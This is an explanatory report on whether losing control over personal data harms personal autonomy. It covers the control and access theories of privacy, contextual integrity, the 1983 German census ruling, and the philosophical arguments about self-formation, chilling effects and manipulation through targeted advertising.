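# Loss of control over personal data and its effect on personal autonomy

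## What personal data, privacy, control and autonomy mean

A person loses control over her personal data when she can no longer determine who records information about her, who passes it on, what others work out from it or what they do with the result. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to reflect on her values and choices, decide for her own reasons, and act on the decision. Many philosophers and lawyers hold that losing control over personal data damages autonomy, and the claim entered German law in 1983, when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a national census. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them could lose much of their "freedom to make self-determined plans or decisions" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*). It named the corresponding right informational self-determination.

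Before anyone can test a claim like the court's, its terms need pinning down, and an example helps.

### One day and four steps

On an ordinary day, a hypothetical woman named Ines carries her phone to work with its location sensor on. At lunch she buys antacids and decaffeinated coffee and shows her loyalty card at the till. She drives home in a car whose sensors log how she brakes. In the evening she asks a chatbot whether her tiredness could be a side effect of a medicine. By midnight an app company, a supermarket, a carmaker and the chatbot's operator each hold new information about her, though nothing has happened to her yet as a result.

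Data about a person can go through four steps. Recording is storing what she did or wrote. Exchange is passing the record from one organisation to another. Inference is deriving a fact about her from other facts, usually with a statistical model. Use is any action that someone takes based on the data, such as showing her an advertisement, setting a price or turning down an application. The order can vary. For example, a data broker, a company that gathers personal data mostly without dealing with the people concerned, may draw an inference and then sell it. Many records never leave the server where they were first stored.

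Ines has the most control over recording. She can switch off the location sensor, leave the card in her purse and keep her question to herself, but she then goes without the directions, the discount and the answer. She may not know that the car has anything to switch off.

Ines has a say in the exchange of her data only if somebody asks her. Otherwise, the deal is between the supermarket and the buyer. The supermarket's own control is limited too. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* points out that once another organisation has downloaded a copy, the copy is outside the first holder's systems, and the holder can no longer enforce its privacy rules there. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that issues policy guidance.) If the supermarket later changes its mind, on its own or because Ines persuades it, it may be unable to get the data back.

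Inference is even harder for her to influence, because it requires no further act from her. If a model links antacids, decaffeinated coffee and tiredness to some illness, she could have prevented that only by withholding those facts, and she had no reason to do so unless she foresaw what they would reveal together. She regains some power over how the information is used, since she can object, correct a mistake or switch to another company. But she has to find out about the use first, which is easier when she is shown an advertisement than when an employer decides not to send her a job offer.

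European law uses one word, "processing", for all of this. In *General provisions*, the opening chapter of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 4 defines the word to include recording, disclosure, combination and use. The article reserves "profiling" for automated processing that evaluates a person, for instance by predicting her health, finances, reliability or movements. A broad definition helps legislators apply the same duties throughout, but it is less useful for finding out where Ines lost control, so the four steps stay separate here.

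### Data she gives, data others observe, data others infer

Personal data is information that someone has linked, or could link, to a particular person, a definition that follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology*. It covers a date of birth or a religion, and also the network address of a computer and the traces of someone's behaviour on social media. Article 4 of the GDPR is similarly broad and covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An identification number, location data or an online identifier may be enough to make someone identifiable, even without a name.

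Whether someone "could link" data to a person depends on who is trying. Suppose a supermarket replaces its customers' names with random codes, keeps the key, and sends the coded purchases to a research firm. The supermarket can restore the names, but the firm perhaps cannot. Van der Sloot and van Schendel (2024) observe in *The Boundaries of Data* that the same dataset can therefore contain personal data in one party's hands and none in another's at the same time. They add that the legal notion of personal data has widened over time in response. A bill known as the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, and in October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to defend the existing definition of personal data in the coming negotiations, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

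A subtler difficulty is that data can be about someone without revealing who she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on information technology takes this point from the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. Someone who points at a man in court and says that Kennedy's murderer must be insane is talking about that man. Someone who says the same thing with no suspect in mind is talking about the murderer, whoever he is. Much commercial data resembles the second remark. An advertiser with a stable profile of "the owner of this phone" (a profile is the set of collected and inferred attributes that an organisation holds about one person) can reach Ines every day for years without learning who she is. If the law covered only data that picks out a known individual, as the first remark does, it might not cover such a profile. The GDPR's mention of online identifiers is evidence against so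 narrow a reading, but anonymity in the everyday sense still does little to stop others from acting on her data.

How the data came about matters as much as whom it concerns. Ines gave the chatbot her question, the supermarket and the carmaker observed her, and whoever concludes that she is ill has inferred it. The OECD builds on a 2014 classification by the privacy specialist Martin Abrams, which rates how aware people are likely to be of each kind of data. The table applies his ratings to her day. The chatbot is an addition, but Ines typed the question herself, so it clearly belongs with the data she gave.

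| Kind of data | Example from the day | Likely awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Her question to the chatbot | High |
| Observed through something she chose to use | Loyalty card purchases, phone location | Medium |
| Observed where she did not expect it | Readings from the car's sensors | Low |
| Calculated by simple arithmetic | Her average spending per visit | Medium to low |
| Inferred with a statistical model | Her risk of developing a disease | Low |

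These are judgements about typical cases, and a driver who has read her car's manual may know more than the table indicates. The OECD also lists acquired data, which an organisation buys or licenses from someone else. That category describes how the organisation obtained the data, so it belongs to the exchange step.

The distinction has legal consequences. The GDPR lets people take data that they "provided" to one company and move it to another. *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), by the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, interprets "provided" broadly. If a company processes her data with her consent or under a contract, Ines can take her search history, her location data and even the heartbeat that a wearable device has tracked. The right doesn't cover data the company created about her, such as a credit score or an assessment of her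 health, which is the kind she is least likely to know about. She can still ask to see it.

### Privacy and control

The modern argument about privacy began in 1890, when two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, complained in *The Right to Privacy* that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded domestic life. They thought existing law offered a remedy. Judges already let people decide how far others might learn their thoughts, sentiments and emotions, and usually called this a right of property. *The Right to Privacy* showed that property could not be the reason. If a husband's diary mentions an evening when he and his wife ate apart, nobody may publish that fact, even though the note has no literary value to steal. The law is protecting the domestic occurrence itself. Warren and Brandeis traced this protection to a principle of "inviolate personality"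 and, borrowing a phrase from the judge Thomas Cooley, to a right "to be let alone".

They worried about publication. The supermarket in the example publishes nothing, and its records may be effective precisely because few people ever see them. Alan Westin's definition in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) fits this situation better, and most later writers start from it. He defined privacy as the claim of people, groups and institutions "to determine for themselves" when and how others receive information about them, and how much. Westin (2003) restated the definition in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* and added how others use the information, which extends the claim from exchange to the last of the four steps.

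People usually quote only the first sentence of Westin's definition. The legal scholar Lisa Austin (2019) points out in *Re-reading Westin* that he went on to describe privacy as a voluntary and temporary withdrawal from society into one of four states: solitude, intimacy within a small group, anonymity among strangers, and reserve, where other people tactfully refrain from prying. On her reading, a person claims the right to choose her own balance between withdrawal and company, and the claim is empty if no state of withdrawal is available to her. Philosophers dispute whether privacy consists in having control or in being left unobserved.

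Control can be direct or indirect. Ines has direct control when she makes the decision, for example by refusing consent. She has indirect control when rules and supervisors restrain others on her behalf. Data protection law offers some of each. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave consumers notice of what credit bureaus held on them and a right to correct it. In 1980, the OECD issued principles that organisations should state a purpose for the data, limit its use and answer to an oversight authority. The GDPR, enforceable since 2018, also combines direct and indirect control, and sets a demanding standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

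All of this concerns informational privacy, meaning who has or can get information about a person. American lawyers also use "privacy" to mean decisional privacy, the freedom to make intimate decisions without interference. The US Supreme Court protected this freedom when it recognised a right to use contraceptives in 1965 and a right to abortion in 1973, though it withdrew the right to abortion in 2022. European lawyers tend to treat such questions as matters of personal freedom rather than privacy. A ban on abortion takes a decision away from a woman even if nobody knows anything about her. Selling her location data after she visits a clinic doesn't itself stop her from doing anything, although a prosecutor might use the data to enforce a ban.

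Another reason to define privacy separately from autonomy is that if "privacy" included the freedom to decide for oneself, losing privacy would mean losing autonomy by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. With separate definitions, it is an open question whether losing control over information damages a person's ability to decide.

### Autonomy, and the difference good options make

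Autonomy also has several meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes moral autonomy, which in Kant's tradition is the capacity to give oneself the moral law, from personal autonomy. This report concerns personal autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulative or distorting outside forces. A person can be influenced by others and still be autonomous. Ines remains autonomous when a friend talks her into seeing a doctor, because the friend gives her reasons and she weighs them.

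Ines can also make her own choices without having any good options. Austin illustrates this with what geographers call a food desert. Imagine a neighbourhood with three small grocery shops, none of which stocks fresh fruit or vegetables, and no transport to anywhere else. The residents make their own choices between shops and between products, but none of those choices is healthy. Better nutritional labels would not help, since the residents already understand the labels. Austin thinks privacy laws centred on informed consent make the same mistake. If every chatbot on the market keeps what its users type, a clearer consent form shows Ines exactly what she is agreeing to but does not give her an alternative.

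Conversely, someone may have a dozen excellent options but pick one because another person has secretly exploited one of her fears. So a complaint that data practices harm autonomy can mean that they impair how a person decides, or that they shrink what she has to decide between. Improving her options would not fix the way she decides, or vice versa. Someone could even accept Austin's point about the shops and still hold that poor options harm welfare rather than autonomy, at least until hardly any choice remains.

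### Five ways in which lost control might harm autonomy

With the terms in place, the general claim breaks up into five more specific ones:

1. Someone whom others constantly observe may lack the room to try out opinions and roles, and so to form a self whose values are her own.
2. She may refrain from lawful acts because others are watching or because she thinks they are, which lawyers call a chilling effect.
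3. Those who know her weaknesses may manipulate her, through hidden influence that bypasses her ability to act on her own reasons.
4. Those who hold her data may dominate her, in the sense that they have an unchecked power to interfere in her life whether or not they use it.
5. Employers, insurers or lenders may consult a profile and offer her less, so that she decides freely among fewer or worse options.

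Evidence of one effect on autonomy is seldom evidence of another. A person who avoids searching for an illness online has changed her behaviour, but nobody has manipulated her. An applicant who never hears of a job has lost an option, but her judgement works as well as before. Each step from exchanging data to acting on it also needs separate proof. A record of someone's location in a broker's files shows that the data was exchanged, but not that anyone drew a conclusion from it, that the conclusion was right, or that anyone acted on it.

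Philosophical argument comes first, because it has to establish what counts as a loss of privacy and why such a loss should reduce autonomy. Two of the five claims depend heavily on it. No short experiment can follow how a self forms, and domination concerns power that its holder may never use, so checking for harm is not enough to show whether domination exists. Audits of websites, apps and data brokers then show what data is recorded and exchanged, though auditors rarely see what recipients do with it. For inference, probability theory helps clarify when a good guess about an undisclosed fact amounts to knowledge of it, and tests of AI models measure how often such guesses are right and how often a model can identify the person behind an anonymous account. Documented cases prove that organisations have used profiles to make decisions about people, but the cases that came to light are a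 poor guide to how common the practice is. Studies of how people behave under observation provide evidence on the chilling effect, and experiments on persuasion provide evidence on manipulation, provided they can distinguish hidden influence from an advertisement that suits its reader. Surveys, consent studies and evaluations of privacy laws come last, since they concern whether people understand the control they formally have and whether legislation has restored any control.

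## Whether privacy is control over information or limited access to it

Suppose the app company that logs Ines's location keeps the log for five years and nobody opens it, although she could not stop the company's staff from doing so. Whether she has lost any privacy depends on what privacy is, and philosophers have two main answers. *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy* (Mainz, 2021) defines both. On the control account, a person has privacy about a fact, with respect to someone else, if and only if she controls whether that other person knows it. On the access account, she has privacy if and only if the other person does not actually access the fact.

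Both definitions make privacy relative to an observer, so Ines can have privacy about her tiredness with respect to her employer but not her sister. Both also describe a condition a person is in, which is separate from whether anyone has violated her right to privacy. *Too Much Info* (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, 2020) gives the example of someone who invites strangers to watch her at home. She has less privacy than before, but the strangers have not violated her right to it.

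### The friend and the diary

The two accounts usually agree in everyday cases. For example, a person who opens someone else's letters both takes away the owner's control over the information and gains access to it. Critics of the control account look for cases where one happens without the other.

In 1983, William Parent described a woman who freely tells a friend everything about herself, however intimate. If privacy is control over information, she has lost none, because she is in control throughout, but Parent thought she had plainly given much of it up. Kevin Macnish's 2018 case involves a loss of control instead. He leaves his diary on a café table and returns half an hour later to find it with a stranger, who hands it back and truthfully tells him that she kept it shut. Macnish holds that although he had no control over who read the diary during that time, he lost no privacy, because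 nobody read it.

A control theorist can answer either case, but Björn Lundgren argued in 2020 that she cannot answer both. Menges (2020) sets out the dilemma in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*. To deal with the friend, the theorist can say that privacy rises and falls with the amount of control a person has. The woman can no longer decide whether her friend passes the secrets on, so she has less control than before and therefore less privacy. But the man who forgot his diary also had less control than before, so he must have lost privacy too, which Macnish finds implausible. To deal with the diary, the theorist can say instead that people have privacy to the degree that others respect their claim to control. The stranger respected the man's claim, so the man kept his privacy. But the friend also respected the woman's claim, because she only listened to what the woman chose to tell her.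 This version therefore implies that the woman lost no privacy, and Parent's objection stands. Lundgren concluded that only an account based on limited access gets both cases right.

### Being the source of what others learn

Menges replies that the answer depends on what "control" means, and borrows a case from John Locke. A man is in a room with someone whose company he enjoys, and he decides to stay. He does not know that the only door is locked. He has no effective choice between staying and going, but he stays because he wants to, and nobody makes him. Menges calls this source control, meaning that what a person does comes from her in the right way, and not from someone else.

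Philosophers of free will use a more elaborate case for the same purpose. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons. Black would have forced Jones to shoot if Jones had wavered, but Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible for the shooting although he could not have avoided it.

Applied to privacy, the idea gives a conditional definition. A person has privacy about a piece of information if and only if, when it flows to others at all, she is the right kind of source of that flow. The man in the café meets the condition because nothing flowed. If the stranger had read the diary, she would have learned its contents without his intending it, and he would have lost privacy. The woman who confides in her friend also meets the condition, since everything the friend learns comes from her. Menges therefore accepts Macnish's verdict and rejects Parent's. In his view, the woman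 has let her friend into her private life without losing any privacy. He takes the same view of the philosopher Peter Railton, who spoke about his depression in a public lecture and let others put the text online.

Menges, in *Three Control Views on Privacy*, adds a case against the idea that privacy is effective choice. Someone e-mails her friends that she has fallen in love, but her housemate has secretly hacked the e-mail service so that no recipient can decipher the message. The housemate has taken away the sender's choice to share her own information, and has perhaps reduced her autonomy, but it would be odd to say that the sender has lost privacy, because fewer people learn her secret than she intended.

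| Case | Privacy as effective choice | Privacy as source control | Access account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman freely tells a friend everything | Kept, as Parent reads it | Kept | Lost |
| A stranger has the diary but leaves it shut | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| The stranger reads the diary | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| A housemate makes e-mails unreadable | Lost | Kept | Kept |

The source control view of confiding becomes harder to accept as the audience grows. Mainz imagines a town whose residents live in brick houses while outsiders wiretap them against their will. The residents then all choose to move into houses of thin, transparent glass, where the wiretappers and every passer-by can see and hear everything from outside. Since the residents chose this, source control implies that they have more privacy behind glass than they had behind brick. Menges replies that people who freely reveal information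 put their future privacy at risk, because listeners can later pass it on without their involvement. This explains some of the unease, but it still implies that the residents have full privacy today, and few people would describe life in a glass house that way.

Menges also leaves open what makes someone the right kind of source, which is the main question for commercial data. He illustrates one answer with Harry Frankfurt's theory of the will, on which the flow must come from a desire to share and a further desire to have that desire. He adds that people who publish their lives online often have less control because they do not understand how the platform works. When Ines shows her loyalty card, she wants the discount and does not know that a model might turn her shopping into a health score. She loses privacy at the till if a person has to understand a flow to be its source, but not if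 showing the card willingly is enough.

Philosophers also use Frankfurt's theory to define autonomy, so the link between privacy and autonomy might be partly a matter of definition. Menges doubts that privacy and autonomy coincide. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could be responsible for her actions in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens, but nobody doubts that people there could have privacy. Privacy therefore presumably needs a weaker kind of control than autonomy does.

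### Negative control and the right to privacy

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt defend control as an account of the right to privacy, and leave open what privacy itself is. In *Too Much Info* they say that a person has positive control if she can give others her information, republican control if others are unable to get at it, and negative control if she can stop anyone who tries. They argue that the right to privacy includes only negative control. If it included positive control, putting one's fingers in one's ears when a colleague began to describe his sex life would violate his right. If it included republican control, a neighbour would violate everyone's rights merely by inventing an X-ray device for seeing through walls, a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson devised in 1975. On their account, A violates B's right to privacy if and only if B involuntarily loses negative control because of something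 A did and is responsible for. Because the account requires responsibility, a passer-by who picks up a diary that the wind has blown open and cannot help reading a line does not violate the owner's right.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt test the access account on a wiretap. In their example, Smith taps his neighbour Jones's telephone, but Jones is on holiday for months and nobody uses the telephone. They think that Smith clearly violates Jones's right to privacy, although he hears nothing, and that the access account cannot explain why.

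Lauritz Munch and Lundgren independently found nearly the same counterexample. In Munch's version, Jones owns a device that detects the tap and could shut it down with a button, but he doesn't push it. Because he could stop Smith, the definition implies that he keeps negative control and that Smith has not violated his right. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021), in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, concede that this is the wrong result and change the definition. A person now has negative control if nobody tries to get her information, or if someone tries and fails because of her deliberate countermeasures, his own incompetence or chance. Smith tries and succeeds, so Jones loses control whether or not he has a button. They compare Jones to the owner of a painting who could fend off a burglar but decides not to, and whose rights the burglar still violates.

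Under this new definition, their original case no longer seems to count as a loss of negative control. The first wiretap picked up nothing because Jones happened to be away, which looks like chance, and an attempt that fails by chance leaves negative control intact. Mainz, writing alone in the same year, found it more natural to call that wiretap an attempted violation. He also argued that negative control does not help define privacy itself. A person loses negative control only when somebody gets the information, so the definition leads to the same verdicts as the access account.

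The more durable part of Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's reply separates privacy from the right to privacy. A car thief possesses the car while the owner has the right to it, so possession and the right to possess can be defined differently. Likewise, they argue, privacy can be a matter of access while the right to privacy is a right of control. Lundgren's *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions* (2021) shows that access theorists can take a similar position, treating exposure to a substantial risk of access as a violation of a person's right to privacy. On this view, a hacker who strips the protection from private files in a cloud store violates the owner's right even if nobody opens them. Lundgren does not commit himself to this position, but he argues that someone who shares the intuition about the hacker need not give up the access account.

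### Bulk collection that nobody reads

Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting internet and telephone data on an enormous scale. No employee looked at most of what the agencies stored. This resembles the diary on the stranger's table, except that the agencies obtained the data deliberately.

According to Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, when the wrong occurs depends on which account is correct. If the right to privacy is a right of control, the NSA violates it by storing the data, because people can then no longer prevent the agency from accessing it. If it is a right against access, the NSA does not violate it until an employee looks at the data. Munch (2024), in *Why the NSA Didn't Diminish Your Privacy ...*, defends the intermediate view that the agency may have violated people's right to privacy without reducing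 their privacy. This view is consistent if the right to privacy is distinct from the condition of having privacy, and Lundgren's version of the access account also allows it. Supporters of the control and access accounts could therefore agree that the agency wronged people whose records nobody opened, and disagree only about whether those people lost privacy.

The implications of source control are less clear. In *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, information flows to other agents, and an unread file has not reached one. But in a footnote to *Three Control Views on Privacy*, Menges holds that data flow as soon as they move away from their source, even if nobody receives them. Copying an e-mail to an agency's server would then seem to be a flow that bypasses the writer, and she would lose privacy as soon as the agency made the copy.

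### Whether a machine can be an observer

Data that no person reads may still pass through a lot of software. The supermarket's model can score Ines's health without any employee seeing her name. On the access account, whether she has lost privacy depends on whether software can have access to information or only people can.

Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, distinguish two senses of "access". Weak access is the mere acquisition of personal information, which a camera or tracking program can do. Strong access requires a subject who perceives or understands the information. Macnish has argued that only strong access matters for privacy, so a security camera does not in itself have the relevant kind of access to anyone. Register and colleagues include both kinds because they matter for different reasons. Strong access affects how others see a person,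 which she may care about for its own sake. Weak access matters for its consequences, as when an algorithm uses someone's data to refuse her a mortgage without any human involvement.

The mortgage example is a problem for anyone who sides with Macnish. On that view, a bank could record everything about Ines, score her and turn her down automatically, and her privacy would be intact. An access theorist can reply that the bank may have wronged her in another way, such as by treating her unfairly. That reply is consistent, but it implies that many commercial uses of data are not privacy issues.

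If strong access to information requires only understanding what the information means, Register and colleagues expected that AI agents might qualify relatively soon. Chatbots already summarise long conversations and answer questions about the people in them, so someone who judges understanding by performance could say that they qualify now. If strong access also requires conscious experience, Register and colleagues thought it less likely, though not impossible, that AI agents would have it soon.

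If AI agents are observers, people who have them in their homes and workplaces are hardly ever alone. If they are not, and the operator keeps the records secure, a client could tell an AI therapist things that nobody would have access to, a degree of privacy no human therapist can offer.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity bases privacy on the norms of the setting in which information flows, rather than on control or access. A flow that fits those norms preserves privacy, and any other flow breaches it. A description of a norm includes the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the rule under which it is shared.

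In an example adapted from Register and colleagues, a client tells a human psychotherapist about her state of mind. The client is both the subject and the sender of the information, and the therapist is the recipient. The type of information is mental health, and the rule is confidentiality, with an exception if the client seriously endangers herself or others. If an AI system replaces the therapist, it may analyse her face and tone of voice as well as her words, which adds a type of information. The company that runs it may get the transcript, which adds a recipient. The system may also alert others to a danger more or less readily than a human would, which changes the rule. Each of these changes departs from the norms of therapy, so each is a possible breach under the theory, even if no human reads the transcript.

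Some departures are improvements, so a second step is to evaluate them. Nissenbaum asks how a change affects the purpose of the setting, here the client's wellbeing, and then other interests of individuals and society. A system that reports too readily breaks confidences unnecessarily, while one that reports too rarely may fail to warn someone whom a human therapist would have warned. A client who can't tell how readily the system reports may also hold back, which makes the therapy worse.

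Contextual integrity avoids the puzzle about machine observers, since a recipient can be a company or a program. It also gives more detailed guidance than a demand for control, which Nissenbaum considers too coarse to settle disputes about subjects such as security cameras and the internet. But the theory needs settled norms to compare a new flow with. When Ines asks a chatbot about her medicine, the chatbot could be compared to a doctor, a pharmacist or a reference book, and people have different expectations for each about who may learn of the question. Someone has to choose the comparison before applying the theory. Register and colleagues see no need to choose among control, access and contextual integrity, and use all three to examine different aspects of how information flows.

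### Powell's objection to arguing from intuitions

Both sides of the dispute between control and access rely heavily on intuitions, and those intuitions conflict. Menges finds it far from obvious that a person gives up privacy by confiding in a friend, while Mainz finds it very counterintuitive to say that the person does not. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt expected very few people to deny that the idle wiretap violates Jones's right, yet Mainz himself has doubted that it does.

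Powell (2025), in *Privacy: Concept, Right, and Underlying Values*, argues that thought experiments may be a suitable way to define the concept of privacy, but that the literature relies on them too heavily to define the right to privacy. She suggests starting instead from the values the right protects, which she takes to be the capacity for relationships, non-domination and autonomy. She argues that these values favour a right to control one's own privacy, which would include the ability to block access and some claims to disclose information where one chooses. These claims to disclose would restore some of the positive control that Mainz and Uhrenfeldt excluded because of the example of the man with his fingers in his ears.

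Powell's approach gives the right a clearer purpose than a collection of cases can. But if autonomy is part of the definition of the right, a violation of the right is not independent evidence that anyone has become less autonomous.

### Data collected but not yet used

Ines's location log sits unopened on a server, and what she would have to show depends on which account of privacy is used. On the access account, she has lost privacy only if somebody looked at the log, and any evidence of that is in the company's own records. If she has a right of control, it may be enough to show that the company holds the log and that she cannot keep its staff out. A control theorist would want the company to delete the log or let her decide what happens to it, while an access theorist could accept encryption and a strict limit on who may open it. Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on why she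 shared her location. If she did so to get directions, keeping the log for five years may breach the norms of that exchange however well the company guards it.

The choice between the two accounts matters less for domination and the chilling effect. Someone who accepts the access account, and so thinks Ines still has her privacy, can consistently hold that the company already has power over her. The chilling effect depends on what she believes. Lundgren discusses a prison cell with a hatch that nobody can open, though the prisoner doesn't know this. The prisoner may behave as if guards were watching, although there is no access and no risk of any. Lundgren thinks that extending the right to privacy to cover this case would confuse having privacy with knowing that one has it.

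## Philosophical arguments that autonomy depends on privacy, and the objections

Even if Ines has lost privacy over her location log, on whichever account of privacy is correct, she may still run her life exactly as before. Anyone who thinks she is now less autonomous has to say why, and philosophers have given at least one argument for each of the five ways lost control might do harm. The arguments rest on quite different assumptions, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

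### Forming a self

In *Privacy, Autonomy, and Self-Concept* (1987), Joseph Kupfer argued that nobody can develop an autonomous self without privacy. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. To be autonomous, a person needs a robust conception of who she is.
2. She can develop and keep that conception only if she has some control over what others can find out about her.
3. Therefore, a person without any such control cannot become, or remain, autonomous.

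*Privacy, Autonomy, and Personalised targeting* (Vold and Whittlestone, 2019) recounts Kupfer's prison example, in which inmates of most prisons lose their privacy completely, their conception of themselves shrinks, and they become less autonomous as a result. But prisons also take away liberty, work and family life, and any of these losses might have the same effect. In addition, few people outside prison lose their privacy so completely.

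A more basic objection is that theories of autonomy that recommend detachment misunderstand how the self forms. Mokrosinska (2017), in *Privacy and Autonomy*, traces this objection to communitarian and feminist philosophers, who pointed out that people get their values largely from their families, religions, nations and other social ties. If autonomy means acting on the values central to one's identity, then someone who withdraws from those ties cuts herself off from the values she is supposed to act on.

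Most defenders of privacy have accepted this and changed their account of what privacy does. Beate Roessler argues that it protects families and intimate relationships as well as individuals, because people become autonomous within them. Ferdinand Schoeman argued that every group pressures its members, and that privacy keeps one group from influencing how a person acts in another. If a man's employer cannot find out which congregation he belongs to, he can worship there without being penalized at work. This reply preserves the second premise in a narrower form. It gives a good reason to stop employers from reading family messages, but a much weaker one to stop a supermarket from recording how many packets of antacids a customer buys.

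Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, links privacy to the self without claiming anything about how selves develop. He defines a person's deep self as the set of things she stably wants for their own sake. Someone may buy a bicycle in order to travel cleanly, want to travel cleanly in order to slow climate change, and want to slow climate change in order to leave future generations a world worth living in. If she wants this last thing for its own sake, and continues to want it, it belongs to her deep self.

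Menges then argues that a person is autonomous about an event when the event expresses her deep self. On his account, her right to privacy is a right that others not cause her personal information to flow unless the flow expresses her deep self and does not conflict with it. Strangers who read her e-mails without regard to what she wants therefore infringe this right and make her less autonomous about what others know about her.

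He had earlier used Frankfurt's theory to illustrate what it means to be the source of an information flow. On that theory, a person must also want to have the desire she acts on. He now rejects this version because small children rarely evaluate their own desires. If his three-year-old daughter has chickenpox and loves it when her grandfather nurses her, a parent who tells the grandfather about the illness does nothing wrong, but Frankfurt's theory would imply that the parent infringes her right to privacy.

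The change leaves Menges with an undemanding notion of autonomy. A critic could object that the valuable kind requires more than stable desires, since even toddlers have those. Menges replies that people have good reasons to want to be the source of what others learn about them. Someone who hates pity is better off if she decides who hears about her hard childhood. A woman who wants to be close to her family loses something if her brother tells their parents about her pregnancy before she can. A father who discusses his adult daughter's health with her doctor against her wishes treats her as less than a competent adult.

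These are good reasons to have a right to privacy, but they are weaker evidence of a loss of autonomy, if autonomy means the ability to reflect, decide and act. The woman whose brother spoke first can still make every other decision in her life as well as before.

### Not knowing who knows what

The best-known argument about inhibition comes from the German census case. *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development* (Rouvroy and Poullet, 2009) recounts that parliament passed the Census Act unanimously, but various associations challenged it and the Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of it. The court contrasted the old card indexes with computer systems, which can store details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds from any distance, and combine them with other collections. *A landmark judgment turns 40* (2023), by BvD, a German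 association of data protection officers, reprints the passage.

Its reasoning amounts to this:

1. To make her own plans, a person needs a fair idea of what the people and institutions around her know about her.
2. If organisations can store, retrieve and combine records without limit, she can no longer form that idea.
3. So unlimited data processing can impede her freedom to plan and decide for herself.

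According to the headnotes of the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), a person has the right to decide, "in principle", on the disclosure and use of her data. The court did not conclude that people own the facts about themselves. Parliament may restrict the right if it serves an overriding public interest and does so in a clear and constitutional statute, and a census can meet these conditions.

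Roberts (2019), in *Privacy in the Republic*, explains Roessler's view that a person who realises that others know what she would rather keep to herself starts to see herself from the outside. She begins to consider how her choices will look as well as what she wants to do, and she may then choose whatever is least likely to attract disapproval. On this account, she is less autonomous even if nobody ever disapproves.

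David Archard objects that this describes a defect of character. In a passage that Roberts quotes, he argues that knowing that others have information about them inhibits people only to the extent that they fear what others will do with it. In his view, someone who cannot act on her own decisions merely because others know her secrets has "a weak personality" and would have trouble acting independently in any case.

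Roberts answers with evidence that the reaction is normal. The Younger Committee, which reported to the British government in 1972, asked people to rank seven social and civil rights issues, and they put privacy first, above free expression. In a study by Christena Nippert-Eng, people thought the blow to their sense of self from a privacy violation was far more serious than the practical consequences. Roberts also cites psychological research suggesting that people in a bad mood adapt more to outside demands and rely less on their own assumptions. However, the survey and the study show that people mind losing privacy, which Archard could accept, and the research on mood did not test what people do when others know things about them.

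A better answer starts from Archard's own concession. If Ines avoids looking up an illness because she thinks an insurer might see the search, she fears how the information would be used, and she need not be timid to fear that. The argument therefore still holds for anyone who reasonably expects consequences. People who are merely timid also hold back, and Archard has shown at most that they share responsibility for doing so.

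The argument doesn't apply to people who never think about data collection. Someone who doesn't know that her car logs her braking will not brake differently because of it. It takes studies of people under observation to find out how many do change their behaviour, and by how much.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that bypasses a person's own reasons. They contrast it with persuasion, which appeals openly to her capacity to deliberate. Vold and Whittlestone adopt this definition and think that attempts at influence fall on a spectrum between the two. Successful manipulation in this sense reduces autonomy more or less by definition, but anyone who argues from it to privacy must still defend the premise that a company with personal data about someone is more likely to manipulate her.

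Vold and Whittlestone defend this premise for what they call personalised targeting, in which a company uses data about a person to tailor both the content and the delivery of a message to her. They argue that such targeting tends to be hidden, partly because people meet too many attempts at influence online to watch out for each one. People also rarely know what a company has found out about them, so they cannot tell when it is using that information.

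Targeted political campaigning also tends to be deceptive. A campaign that addresses everyone has to mention many of a candidate's policies, because different voters care about different things, but one that knows a voter well can show her only the policies she will like. If she doesn't realise that the campaign chose them for her, she will think she has seen a fair picture of the candidate. In the extreme case, a candidate presents herself as a supporter of gun control to some voters and as an opponent to others.

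Vold and Whittlestone add that the companies' aims often differ from those of their users. For example, Facebook wants people to keep using the site, while a user might be better off if they stopped scrolling.

But influence can be hidden without subverting anyone's reasons. Suppose Ines has a stomach complaint and sees an advertisement for a clinic that treats it. The advertisement gives her a reason to go, and she can weigh that reason whether or not she knows why the advertisement appeared on her screen. Roberts accepts that some customers may welcome advertising that saves them a search. Vold and Whittlestone have shown why targeting is often hidden, but the definition they use also requires that the influence subvert a person's reasons.

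The gun control example offers the start of a reply. The voter does weigh reasons, but somebody else has picked them so that they all point the same way, and she would weigh them differently if she knew. The reply works best where people expect to see what everyone else sees, as with news or a candidate's programme. It works less well for ordinary advertisements, since nobody expects a clinic to list its faults. If the campaign told the voter that it had chosen these policies for her and showed her the others, much of the deception would disappear, although the campaign would know as much about her as before. The argument therefore mainly supports controlling how others use data.

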